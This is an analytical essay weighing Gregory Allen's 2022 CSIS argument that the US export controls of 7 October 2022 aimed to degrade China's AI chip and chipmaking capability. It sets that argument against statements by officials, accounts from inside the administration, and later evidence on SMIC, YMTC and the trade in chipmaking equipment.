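# Gregory Allen's "Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI": the argument and the evidence on the 2022 US export controls

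## What Allen argued in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, sharply restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence and of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Later that month Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analyzed these October 7 controls in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). He argued that the United States, which had previously tried only to keep China a few steps behind, was now trying to push China's most advanced chipmakers below the level they had already reached.

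Allen directed the AI Governance Project at CSIS at the time. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the report. By December 2025, when he gave the Senate testimony *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Allen was a senior adviser at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center.

### Chips, tools and the policy before October 2022

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which engineers spread over many chips working at once. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so their usefulness for training depends on both how many operations each one performs per second and how fast it can pass data to other chips. The combined processing power available to a developer is usually called compute. Chipmakers raise performance largely by shrinking the transistors, the switches inside a chip, and they name each manufacturing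 generation, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced chip.

Very few companies can do any of this work at the most advanced level. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that making a chip can involve thousands of steps over two months, in a plant that costs billions of dollars, and that a single machine can cost more than $100 million. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software, a market led by the US-headquartered firms Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics. Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC then make the chips with tools from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2022 the United States made only 12 percent of the world's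 chips and none of the most advanced, but it had leverage because no advanced plant could run without American equipment. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain where a few US or allied firms supply something that others cannot yet replace.

Before 2022 Washington aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, with limits that moved up as technology advanced. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" when he rejected it in a September 2022 speech. Many earlier controls also targeted particular buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but Allen points out that the university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeons it got through shell companies. He concludes that a ban on sales to the Chinese military will fail if Chinese companies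 can still buy, because the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the military access to the best commercial technology.

The new policy became public in stages. At the end of August 2022 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. BIS sent this order in an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement directly on a company and which it rarely uses, according to the law firm newsletter Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022). Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022) reported that the order also covered any future Nvidia chip roughly equivalent to the A100, and that it put about $400 million of Nvidia's sales at risk that quarter. AMD received a similar order for its MI250. Horwitz's *U.S. export ban on some advanced AI chips* (2022) reported that experts expected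 the orders to hit almost every large Chinese company that ran a public cloud or trained advanced AI.

Industry executives and analysts told Lee and Nellis (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia, AMD chips seen boosting Chinese rivals*, that the ban would open up business for Chinese start-ups. Allen begins with a careful version of this complaint. Chinese designers could not win customers because their chips were slower than Nvidia's, and they could not catch up without customers, because chip design benefits from scale and programmers prefer the system others already use. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one brokerage's estimate, and its CUDA software, which solves many hard programming problems for free, kept buyers from switching. On this argument, without Nvidia, that spending would have to go elsewhere. Chinese data centres would suffer for a few years, but China would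 then have a chip design industry that it would not otherwise have had.

Allen accepts this reasoning but says it applies only to the partial policy disclosed in September. He argues that blocking sales alone would have made no sense, so Washington must have planned something more, which turned out to be the October 7 controls. The rest of his report depends on the same argument, since each further restriction has to block a way around the controls that the previous one left open.

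### Four chokeholds

Allen calls the restrictions chokeholds. To see how they fit together, suppose a design firm in Shanghai wants to sell Chinese cloud providers a replacement for the A100. This is plausible, since CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* put the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon perhaps a year behind Nvidia in design quality before the controls.

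**AI chips.** The ban on selling advanced AI chips to China only helps this firm, for the reasons the critics gave. The ban is formally a licence requirement, but BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so it will normally refuse them. The ban also binds sellers outside the United States, because BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

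Allen gives the threshold as 300 trillion operations per second combined with an interconnect, the link to other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. A chip has to meet both conditions, which spares the powerful processors in game consoles. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is slightly more complicated. A chip can do more operations per second when the numbers it works on are shorter, so BIS multiplies the two quantities. It controls a chip if

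bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800, and transfer rate ≥ 600 GB/s.

Allen's figure of 300 is therefore right for 16-bit numbers, while at 8 bits the same line falls at 600. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, which gives

312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992.

That is 4 percent over the line. The chip's NVLink connection runs at 600 GB/s, exactly at the interconnect threshold. The data sheet also lists doubled figures for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but BIS does not count those. BIS very likely had this chip in mind when it set the threshold. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, which left an obvious gap: a designer could reduce either figure and sell the resulting chip. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 BIS replaced the interconnect test with a measure of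 performance density, as Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel (2023) describe in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

**Design software and foreign manufacturing.** The Shanghai firm now has eager customers, but to serve them it needs software to design the chip and, since Chinese manufacturers lag, a factory abroad to make it. BIS has singled out 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, the list of bodies to which exports need a licence. If the firm is one of them, it could not lawfully buy American design software even before October, and now factories abroad that depend on US technology may not make chips of any kind for it. If it is not, those factories still may not make it an AI chip above the threshold. Pirated software doesn't help, because a manufacturer that accepted the finished design would risk losing its own supply of American tools.

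Although Allen lists design software first in this chokehold, most of the new force comes from the limits on manufacturing. He compares it with earlier US measures against HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, which drove HiSilicon out of the market for several years. He says the purpose is to put the 28 "chip design and supercomputing firms" out of business. That description is loose, because BIS names four universities and seven state supercomputing centres among the 28, along with surveillance companies such as Dahua and Megvii, and a defence university cannot go out of business as a firm can. Cambricon was not on the list, which surprised Allen, and he expected BIS to add it soon.

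**Chipmaking equipment.** One route remains, and Allen notes that Huawei had already announced something like it. The firm can design with old, pirated software and manufacture inside China. It goes to SMIC, the country's most advanced maker of logic chips, the kind that do the processing. Here it runs into the thresholds for chip plants:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with any non-planar transistor (in practice the FinFET design, which nearly all chips from 16 nm down share);
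- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

Allen says Intel began mass production at 14 nm in 2014 and SMIC only in 2022. Under the new rules, shipping American equipment for making such logic chips to any Chinese company requires a licence, which BIS expects to refuse. The Shanghai firm can perhaps get chips from SMIC's existing 14 nm line for as long as it runs, but can't count on a second line.

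**Equipment components.** Because SMIC could turn to Chinese toolmakers, BIS also requires a licence for American goods used to develop or produce chipmaking tools in China. Allen describes this as a block on components in the Commerce Control List, the list of goods that BIS considers sensitive. He understates the rule's scope, since it covers "any item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which includes ordinary goods that aren't on the list. Allen regards these components as the most durable American advantage, because a Chinese toolmaker without them would have to repeat seven decades of American work.

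The imaginary firm ends up with a design and waiting customers but no reliable manufacturer. As long as it stays off the Entity List, it can still have a weaker chip, below the threshold, made in Taiwan. Dutch or Japanese companies might also one day build tools without American technology, and the foreign direct product rule would not cover those tools.

### Where "degrade" comes from

Most of this would fit a policy of freezing China at a fixed technical level while others advance. Allen makes a stronger claim about chip manufacturing, that Washington is trying to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level". He bases this on a narrow set of plants that were already making chips beyond the thresholds, above all SMIC's 14 nm plant and the most advanced plants of YMTC, a NAND memory maker that Apple had been considering as a supplier.

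BIS began requiring licences for certain advanced tools sent to Chinese chip plants. For plants that already make chips beyond the thresholds, the requirement covers every item subject to the regulations, including old tools, inspection machines and spare parts. BIS also ruled out every licence exception for these plants, including the one that ordinarily lets companies send replacement parts. A separate provision bars "US persons", both individuals and companies, from servicing equipment at these plants without a licence, even equipment that American export law does not otherwise cover. The rules mainly affect Chinese-owned plants, because BIS exempted plants whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries from the presumption of denial, and the Commerce Department gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences for their operations in China.

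Losing service matters because chip plants rely on suppliers to keep their machines running. The supplier's engineers are often on site to advise, troubleshoot and make repairs. A month after the report, Allen (2022) wrote in *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* that losing software updates, spare parts and advice was the equivalent of a "technological death sentence", and compared the plants to airlines cut off from Boeing and Airbus.

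The legal text supports Allen's account of what the rules cover, but it is less clear whether it also proves an aim to degrade China's existing capability. In July 2022, the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had managed to produce 7 nm chips with tools designed for 14 nm and above, according to ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (Bresnick and Sher, 2022). China's "current level" was therefore arguably already better than the 14 nm that Allen takes as his benchmark, which puts the threshold even further below it. But if a manufacturer can make newer chips with older tools, an official who wanted only a freeze would also have a reason to keep older tools out of that manufacturer's best plant. The limits on spare parts and repairs are much harder to explain as a freeze, because refusing to repair a machine that already works at the permitted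 level reduces existing capacity.

Allen's phrase for the whole policy, "strangling with an intent to kill", goes further than this evidence. His colleagues used milder language when they restated his four objectives in CSIS's *Seismic Shift*. They wrote of limiting China's technological development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future, which a freeze would also do.

### Intentions, predictions and gaps

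Allen's report mixes claims about what Washington wanted with claims about what would happen in China. These claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other, since officials can fail to achieve what they intend.

Allen says that the administration wanted to degrade Chinese chipmaking and to put SMIC's 14 nm line, YMTC's most advanced plants, and the listed design and supercomputing organisations out of business. He adds that it meant to hold the AI-chip thresholds constant, which would be the clearest break with the sliding scale. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a sliding scale could keep China one doubling behind indefinitely, while a cap fixed at the 2022 frontier would leave it one doubling behind in 2024, two in 2026 and three in 2028. Allen gives no source for the intention to hold the thresholds constant, and the legal text doesn't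 contain it. BIS made no promise to leave them alone and invited comments on whether a broader or different scope was warranted.

Allen makes some forecasts much more confidently than others. He writes that without support teams and spare parts, SMIC's and YMTC's advanced plants "may be forced to slow or halt production". He adds that even if they keep running, other Chinese plants are unlikely to join them soon, and the gap in AI chips will widen as the rest of the world advances. By November he had stopped hedging about the immediate consequences and called them "essentially guaranteed to be disastrous for China", because nobody could replace American technology in the near or medium term.

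Allen approved of the policy, which he called "astutely targeted", but he listed weak points, several of which bear directly on his forecasts. Chinese firms had been buying far more chipmaking tools than demand justified, and he admitted that nobody yet knew what effect this stockpile would have. Chinese buyers spent $29.6 billion on such equipment in 2021, or 29 percent of the world market, up from $6.46 billion in 2016.

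Another gap was that the chip controls applied by location, so they covered an American company's data centre in China but not a Chinese company's data centre in India. Allen imagined large Chinese cloud companies ordering 10 percent more chips than they needed at dozens of foreign sites and smuggling the surplus into China. BIS was also slow to list organisations. A Chinese organisation can change shell companies in days or weeks, but BIS had not listed even Cambricon in time for the announcement. Allen was somewhat reassured by a companion rule that would let the Commerce Department effectively block exports to a Chinese organisation within 60 days.

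The policy was also unilateral. Taiwan signalled at once that its companies would comply, but the United States still needed Europe, Japan and South Korea to cooperate. Allen came to treat the possibility that they would not as the central risk. He compared it to Britain's sale of 25 Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946. Soviet engineers copied the engines and built MiG-15 fighters around the copies, which Britain's allies then faced. If US allies supplied China with substitutes for American tools, he wrote, the policy could in the long term be disastrous for the United States rather than for China.

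Finally, Allen thought BIS itself was perhaps the most important problem. The agency expected the new rules to bring about 1,700 more licence applications a year, and it also had to catch evaders, who now had far more to gain if they succeeded. Congress had raised the agency's budget, but mostly for unrelated work such as regulating exports of small firearms.

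## What officials said and wrote about their aims

Jake Sullivan announced the change of policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the controls appeared. According to the text published by the White House, he abandoned the "sliding scale" approach and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Allen's reading depends on that phrase meaning more than advancing faster than China.

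A country can widen its lead by advancing faster, holding its rival in place or pushing it back. Suppose the best chipmakers are at generation ten and China is at generation eight. If the leaders reach twelve while China stays at eight, the lead grows from two generations to four. If China also falls back to seven, the lead grows to five. Taken literally, "as large as possible" favours pushing China back, but people rarely mean the phrase that literally, and Sullivan spent most of the speech on how the United States could move faster, through research funding, visas for scientists and the $52 billion CHIPS Act for domestic chipmaking.

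Sullivan does use the word "degrade" two paragraphs later in the speech, when discussing Russia. He said the sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". The remark is about armies, so anyone who cites it to support Allen's reading has to assume that it also applies to Chinese industry.

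The US export controls on Russia and China were related. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Sullivan, referring to the foreign direct product rule, asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. But officials can use the same legal tool for different ends, and Allen wrote in his CSIS report that Washington wanted to cause a recession in Russia but not in China.

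In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan later credited the first Trump administration with pioneering this kind of restriction when it kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns, out of China. That precedent looks more like a freeze, because it stopped Chinese chipmakers from advancing but took nothing away from the plants they were already running.

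### The reasons BIS gave

In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It gives the same reasons in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS doesn't mention wanting to ruin a company or lower China's technical level in either document. This is only weak evidence against Allen, because BIS's legal powers rest on national security and foreign policy, so its lawyers would have written the preamble in those terms whatever officials privately wanted.

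The passages where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes beyond military uses are more informative. In one, it writes that "the ability to produce indigenously within China these types of advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips) would be contrary to American interests. SMIC and YMTC already had that ability in October 2022, so BIS was objecting to China's existing capabilities as well as to those it might gain. The word "indigenously" also matters, because BIS was willing to consider licences for foreign-owned plants in China that made equally advanced chips.

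BIS also kept the licence exception that allowed servicing and replacement parts for AI chips and the computers that contain them, but made no such exception for advanced Chinese chip plants. It explained that the exception would cover repairs and software updates for anything exported lawfully. A Chinese cloud company that had bought A100s in 2021 could therefore keep them running, unless they were in a machine big enough to count as a supercomputer.

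The same rule freezes China's stock of AI chips and wears down its advanced chip plants. Its drafters could have written a freeze for the plants too, as they did for the chips, but they chose something harsher. This is better evidence for Allen's reading than anything in Sullivan's speech. A defender of the milder reading could rightly point out that a data centre only uses the chips it has, while a plant makes new ones every month. That difference explains why BIS might tolerate the one and want to stop the other, but stopping a plant that already works is still what Allen meant by "degrade".

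### Estevez in front of an audience

Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, took questions on 27 October 2022 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (CNAS, 2022), is useful because he was answering sceptical people without a script, although he had an interest in sounding moderate.

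He said that, "despite some of the views out there", the controls were about national security, not the "economic destruction of China". Asked how Beijing might retaliate, he called the controls "a targeted shutdown of using our capability against us", not a massive shutdown of Chinese industry. China could still make chips at 28 nm and above for washing machines and airbags.

Estevez's statement clashes with Allen's phrase "strangling with an intent to kill", but more in tone than in content. Allen had also written that the targets were limited. Estevez says he is shutting down the use of American technology, which for a plant full of American machines comes close to shutting down the plant. He explained that the restriction on US persons was there so that none of them could "go and calibrate the tool", meaning maintain equipment that Chinese plants already had.

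Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked Estevez whether he had weighed the harm to China's economy, which might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez replied that economic harm could be a consideration but that national security would override it. This suggests that he accepted economic damage without seeking it. He also spoke more mildly about China than about Russia, which fits this reading. He compared the controls on Russia to an anaconda slowly squeezing the Russian military, while on China he said that BIS had blocked components partly to slow down Chinese toolmaking and that "we've slowed them down enough".

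Near the end, Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the chip threshold would rise as technology advanced or stay fixed while the best chips of the time became ordinary. Allen's forecast of a widening gap depends on the answer, which the transcript gives as "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor." The sentence is garbled, but it is hard to read as anything other than a fixed threshold. Allen had cited nobody on this point, so the answer is important support for his forecast.

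The remark is also a single spoken sentence about what Estevez expected. A few minutes earlier he had said that the administration used to try to keep two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". Taken literally, that describes a less ambitious policy than the one it replaced. He can't have meant that, so his exact wording is weak evidence.

### The dispute inside the administration

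The fullest insider account is Chivvis and Hsia (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace of how the Biden administration carried out its China strategy, which drew on interviews with the officials involved. It describes a long argument in which the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, wanted strict controls and had the support of the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy. The Treasury opposed strict controls most vocally, with some support from Commerce and the US Trade Representative. The NSC's technology staff settled their approach in the summer of 2021 and had a plan by the end of that year, but high-level deliberation delayed it until October 2022.

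Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. Biden sided with the NSC staff, who thought that AI capability grew exponentially with compute, so small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later.

This makes Estevez's public account look incomplete. He told his audience that no one had ever asked him to balance the controls against trade. That may be true of him personally, but the economic departments had certainly been asking for that balance.

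Chivvis and Hsia confirm that the administration broke with the sliding scale, replacing the goal of a sufficient lead with that of the largest possible American advantage, because developers could combine older chips to match newer ones. If each generation doubles performance, four chips from two generations back do roughly the work of one new chip. A country two generations behind can therefore still train the same model, but it pays more for hardware and electricity. Most officials assumed that China would get around those costs.

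Chivvis and Hsia don't take this argument further, but it affects Allen's reading. If large numbers of old chips are good enough, freezing China at 14 nm doesn't solve the problem, because a 14 nm plant running for ten years can fill a great many data centres. An official who believed the argument therefore had a reason to want that plant to stop operating.

Nobody in Chivvis and Hsia's account says that the aim was to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level. The officials they interviewed speak of slowing China's progress, and the Treasury objected that slowing it wouldn't work. If the NSC had openly proposed to go further, its opponents at the Treasury would probably have remembered, since they had little reason to protect the policy. This is only weak evidence, because it rests on what officials didn't say, and Chivvis and Hsia cover the whole dispute in a few pages.

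They also report that officials decided against static restrictions and planned to update the controls gradually each year as semiconductors advanced, which seems to contradict both Estevez and Allen. Thea Kendler, who was responsible for export administration at BIS, similarly told The Wire China that the information behind the line kept changing, so BIS had to keep updating the line.

This is a real contradiction only if BIS raises the threshold as better chips come out, which would bring back the sliding scale. Extending the controls to cover chips that companies have designed around them would bring China no closer to the frontier. The record of the Biden years points to the second kind of update. When officials were preparing the 2023 revision, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia could already sell under the 2022 rule. The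 White House and the other three agencies refused. Allen was therefore wrong that Washington would leave the thresholds alone, but the changes made the policy stricter than he had described.

Former officials told The Wire China that Biden asked his staff to "be surgical" and to keep the controls narrow. Four people also recalled him saying "Go for the jugular", but he was talking about economic and technological competition with China more broadly, so the remark doesn't directly support Allen's strangling metaphor.

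Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, changed her emphasis over time. In 2022 she called the rules a defensive strategy "to prevent China from getting to the next step" (CSIS, *A Seismic Shift*), which implies freezing China at its current level. In 2023 the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, asked her to loosen the controls, and she told reporters, "of course, I said no" (Fortune, 2023). By December 2024 she was saying that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" (The Wire China).

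Raimondo's last remark may reflect an old doubt rather than an admission of failure, since Chivvis and Hsia place her close to the Treasury's view from the start. It also concerns whether such a policy can work, so it is little evidence of what her colleagues wanted from it. In the same month, she told a defence forum that she had to make "damn sure" China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe.

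### How others read the rules

Several analysts reached Allen's conclusion in the first weeks after the controls were announced. His colleague Matthew Reynolds wrote in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls "actively seek to degrade China's current chipmaking capabilities" rather than merely forestall their advance. The summary of *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Sheehan (2022), describes the rules as an attempt to "fatally undermine" Chinese chip fabrication.

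*A Seismic Shift*, by others at CSIS, was more cautious. It said the intention was to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" Chinese development, and quoted an industry observer who thought the aim was to degrade China's "ability to try to catch up". This differs from Allen's claim, because a country can lose its ability to catch up while keeping the capabilities it already has.

Allen, Reynolds and Sheehan all know the subject, so their agreement is some evidence for this reading. But they were working mainly from the same public material, so their agreement shows that the text of the rule suggests this reading, and adds little evidence about what officials said to each other.

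People repeated Allen's phrases more than his argument. Three years later, The Wire China quoted one unnamed observer who had used Allen's words, calling the policy a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations", and another who had called it "an act of war". Doug O'Laughlin of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the same outlet that the ban on AI chip sales was "a strangling". BIS continued to allow repairs under that part of the policy, and the case for the word "degrade" is weakest there.

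Some critics thought the policy too sweeping because advanced chips have so many civilian uses. Bateman's question to Estevez reflected this concern, and the researcher Kevin Klyman told Fortune that the effects reached "China's technology sector writ large". Other critics thought the policy was a stopgap that would push China into making its own chips. Both criticisms are about the policy's results, and even if the damage was as broad as the first group said, that doesn't show that Washington wanted it.

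Beijing denounced the controls as "technological bullying" but did little at first, which Reynolds attributed partly to the Communist Party's upcoming congress. Xi Jinping's report to the congress on 16 October referred several times to self-reliance in science and technology. Reynolds expected the controls to confirm an existing belief in Beijing that the United States wanted to block China's rise. The Hill's *China's containment conspiracy theories finally come true* pointed out that Chinese officials had made that accusation for decades about all sorts of American policies, but agreed that this time it was correct in one narrow technical field. Because Beijing would have made the accusation anyway, it is little help in deciding whether the accusation was true.

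### Closing plants and destroying firms

Allen's harshest claim was that Washington wanted to put certain plants and organisations "out of business". The evidence is quite different for the two.

The claim is fair for SMIC's 14 nm line and YMTC's most advanced plants. BIS objected to China's ability to make chips this advanced, and it cut off parts and repairs to the plants that made them, so those lines would close if the policy worked.

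Estevez's agency is unlikely to have wanted to bankrupt SMIC. He insisted that the Entity List is not really a blacklist, and said he could still approve sales of less advanced tools to a company on it. Allen noted that China's manufacturing capacity was overwhelmingly in older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly left alone.

Officials' aims are hardest to establish for the 28 listed organisations. BIS's stated reasons concern their military work. For example, it believed that supercomputers at four of them were used in nuclear explosive activities. It extended the rule to goods made abroad because ordinary controls would miss the many supercomputer parts that are based on American technology but made in foreign factories. Losing every foreign factory could easily put a commercial chip designer on the list, such as Phytium, out of business, and officials must have known this after what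 similar measures had done to HiSilicon. But no official quoted in these documents or interviews names bankruptcy as a goal. Allen inferred that goal from the severity of the rules, which is reasonable evidence that officials were prepared to accept bankruptcies but poor evidence that they wanted them.

How severe a control looks on paper does not reliably predict its results. In 2025, Allen told The Wire China that under the first Trump administration's controls on Huawei, there had been "a massive gap" between the pain officials thought they would inflict and the pain they did inflict, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports.

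## What company cases, trade data and statistical studies show about chipmaking

Allen expected the October 7 controls to slow or stop the most advanced production lines at SMIC and YMTC, which would push Chinese chipmaking below its 2022 level, but this did not happen at SMIC.

### SMIC since 2022

At the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made at 7 nm. That October, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank critical of the chip controls, noted in *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) that SMIC had used older equipment. SMIC had already produced some 7 nm chips before the controls, so the phone was not a large technical step. But a flagship phone needs millions of processors, which a stalled plant could not have delivered.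 This suggests that the 14 nm equipment SMIC uses for these chips was still running.

The same chip looks much worse when compared with Huawei's own earlier chips. Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that Huawei launched its first 7 nm phone processor in August 2018, weeks after Apple. TSMC made that processor, but the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and it was three years before Huawei was selling 7 nm processors again. China's best manufacturer had advanced, but its best-known chip designer had lost about five years because of a measure that predated the October 7 controls.

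SMIC's latest process, N+3, is the third generation of its 7 nm technology. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that N+3 packs in transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, introduced in 2020, but can't match modern processes in performance or efficiency. SMIC makes N+3 chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass costs money and adds chances for error.

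Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters as much as density. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large chips. At a yield of 80 percent the plant gets 48 working chips from it. At 30 percent it gets 18, so it needs almost three times as many wafers for the same output. SMIC doesn't publish yields for N+3, so outsiders can't easily tell what its best chips cost to make, even by taking them apart.

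SMIC clearly can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand. In their *DIGITIMES* article *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call this shortage a more immediate constraint than chip design. Still, the company as a whole is thriving. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that second-quarter revenue had risen 36.1 percent in a year, that SMIC was using 93.7 percent of its capacity and that it was raising prices. He argued that American sanctions had given SMIC a captive market, since Chinese AI chip designers who can't use TSMC have few alternatives.

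*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*, puts SMIC's third-quarter revenue at $3.19 billion. These totals are weak evidence about the advanced lines, because SMIC's co-chief executive credited unexpectedly strong demand for power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers, most of which don't need a 7 nm process. Much of the growth is therefore in business that the controls did not restrict.

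### YMTC and the head start

YMTC fits Allen's forecast better. Allen told the Senate that American controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in NAND memory, YMTC's field, though he added that the setback might be temporary. He didn't say which controls he meant, but the October 7 controls are the most likely, because he also said that no significant American controls applied to YMTC in 2019.

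YMTC had nevertheless begun replacing American tools that year. Allen cites a Nikkei Asia report that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project full time, and that the company formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. YMTC therefore had about three years to prepare before Washington cut off its parts and service. This probably reduced the damage, but it also makes the case harder to use as evidence, since any later recovery would be partly due to work that began before the controls.

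Allen gives no figures for YMTC's output or for the number of layers in its memory chips. His testimony is good evidence that the company declined for a time, but it can't show whether YMTC was still below its 2022 level in late 2026.

### Where the tools came from

In 2022 Allen listed China's stockpile of equipment and the possible reluctance of American allies among the policy's weak points, and both turned out to matter. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines monthly exports of chips, chipmaking tools and related inputs from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products that American controls covered with products and destinations that the controls did not affect, before and after four rounds of restrictions.

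American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and American equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports to China from the other countries rose by 66 percent. They rose by 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan, but fell by 38 percent from Taiwan. China's total equipment imports rose.

Japan and the Netherlands announced in March 2023 that they would introduce their own export licensing rules, according to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023). Japan's rules took effect in July, nine months after the American ones. They cover 23 categories of equipment, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The Netherlands bars exports of EUV machines and requires licences for some of the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines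 that Chinese plants use instead.

This gap doesn't account for all of the rise. Bonnet and colleagues attribute a 28 percent increase to the October 2022 round of controls and a 74 percent increase to the late 2023 round, when Japan's controls were already in force. Chinese buyers could still legally buy many machines, and they expected further restrictions.

There are two reasons to treat the 66 percent estimate with care. First, China was rapidly building chip plants anyway, and when Bonnet and colleagues allow for monthly swings in demand for broad groups of products, the estimate drops to about 37 percent. Second, customs data record where a machine was shipped from, and American toolmakers also ship from abroad. Allen's 2024 study for CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times equipment exports to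 China from American soil in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. KLA and Applied Materials were expanding their plants in Singapore, whose equipment exports to China rose by 94 percent, so some of the apparent switch to foreign suppliers may be American companies shipping from other countries.

The same CSIS study helps explain why the ban on parts and service did less immediate damage than Allen had predicted. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, two Dutch toolmakers, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment and spare parts they had bought. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. American companies could also legally service China's older plants, and Allen said there was reason to suspect that some Chinese firms had deceived American suppliers to get advice for their advanced production lines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study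 of the West's Cold War export controls, argues that they failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the present system is similarly porous.

Chinese toolmakers remained small. CSIS estimates that they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while Bernstein Research estimates 15 percent. Almost all of the equipment they supplied was for older processes. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* puts China's self-sufficiency in equipment at 13.6 percent in 2024. The three figures come from different methods, so they can't show how fast the share is growing.

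Chinese toolmakers such as Naura grew quickly both before and after October 2022. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers kept rising after 2021, but more slowly. Allen suggests that demand and state support were already near their limit before the new controls, which then cut off American components and expertise. He also suggests that customers may have been busy buying foreign machines while they still could. He says he can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

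Lithography is the weakest part of the Chinese supply chain. Beijing's 2015 plan called for Chinese-made immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, but Bernstein thought in 2024 that China might miss its equipment goals. Huawei filed an EUV patent in 2022, which shows that it was interested in the technology but not that it had a working machine. As of July 2026, SMIC's N+3 process still did not use EUV.

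### What happened to listed companies

Most statistical studies of export controls look at the Entity List because it names companies and gives the date each one lost access. That makes comparison easier, but the studies therefore cover surveillance firms, telecoms companies and many others as well as chipmakers.

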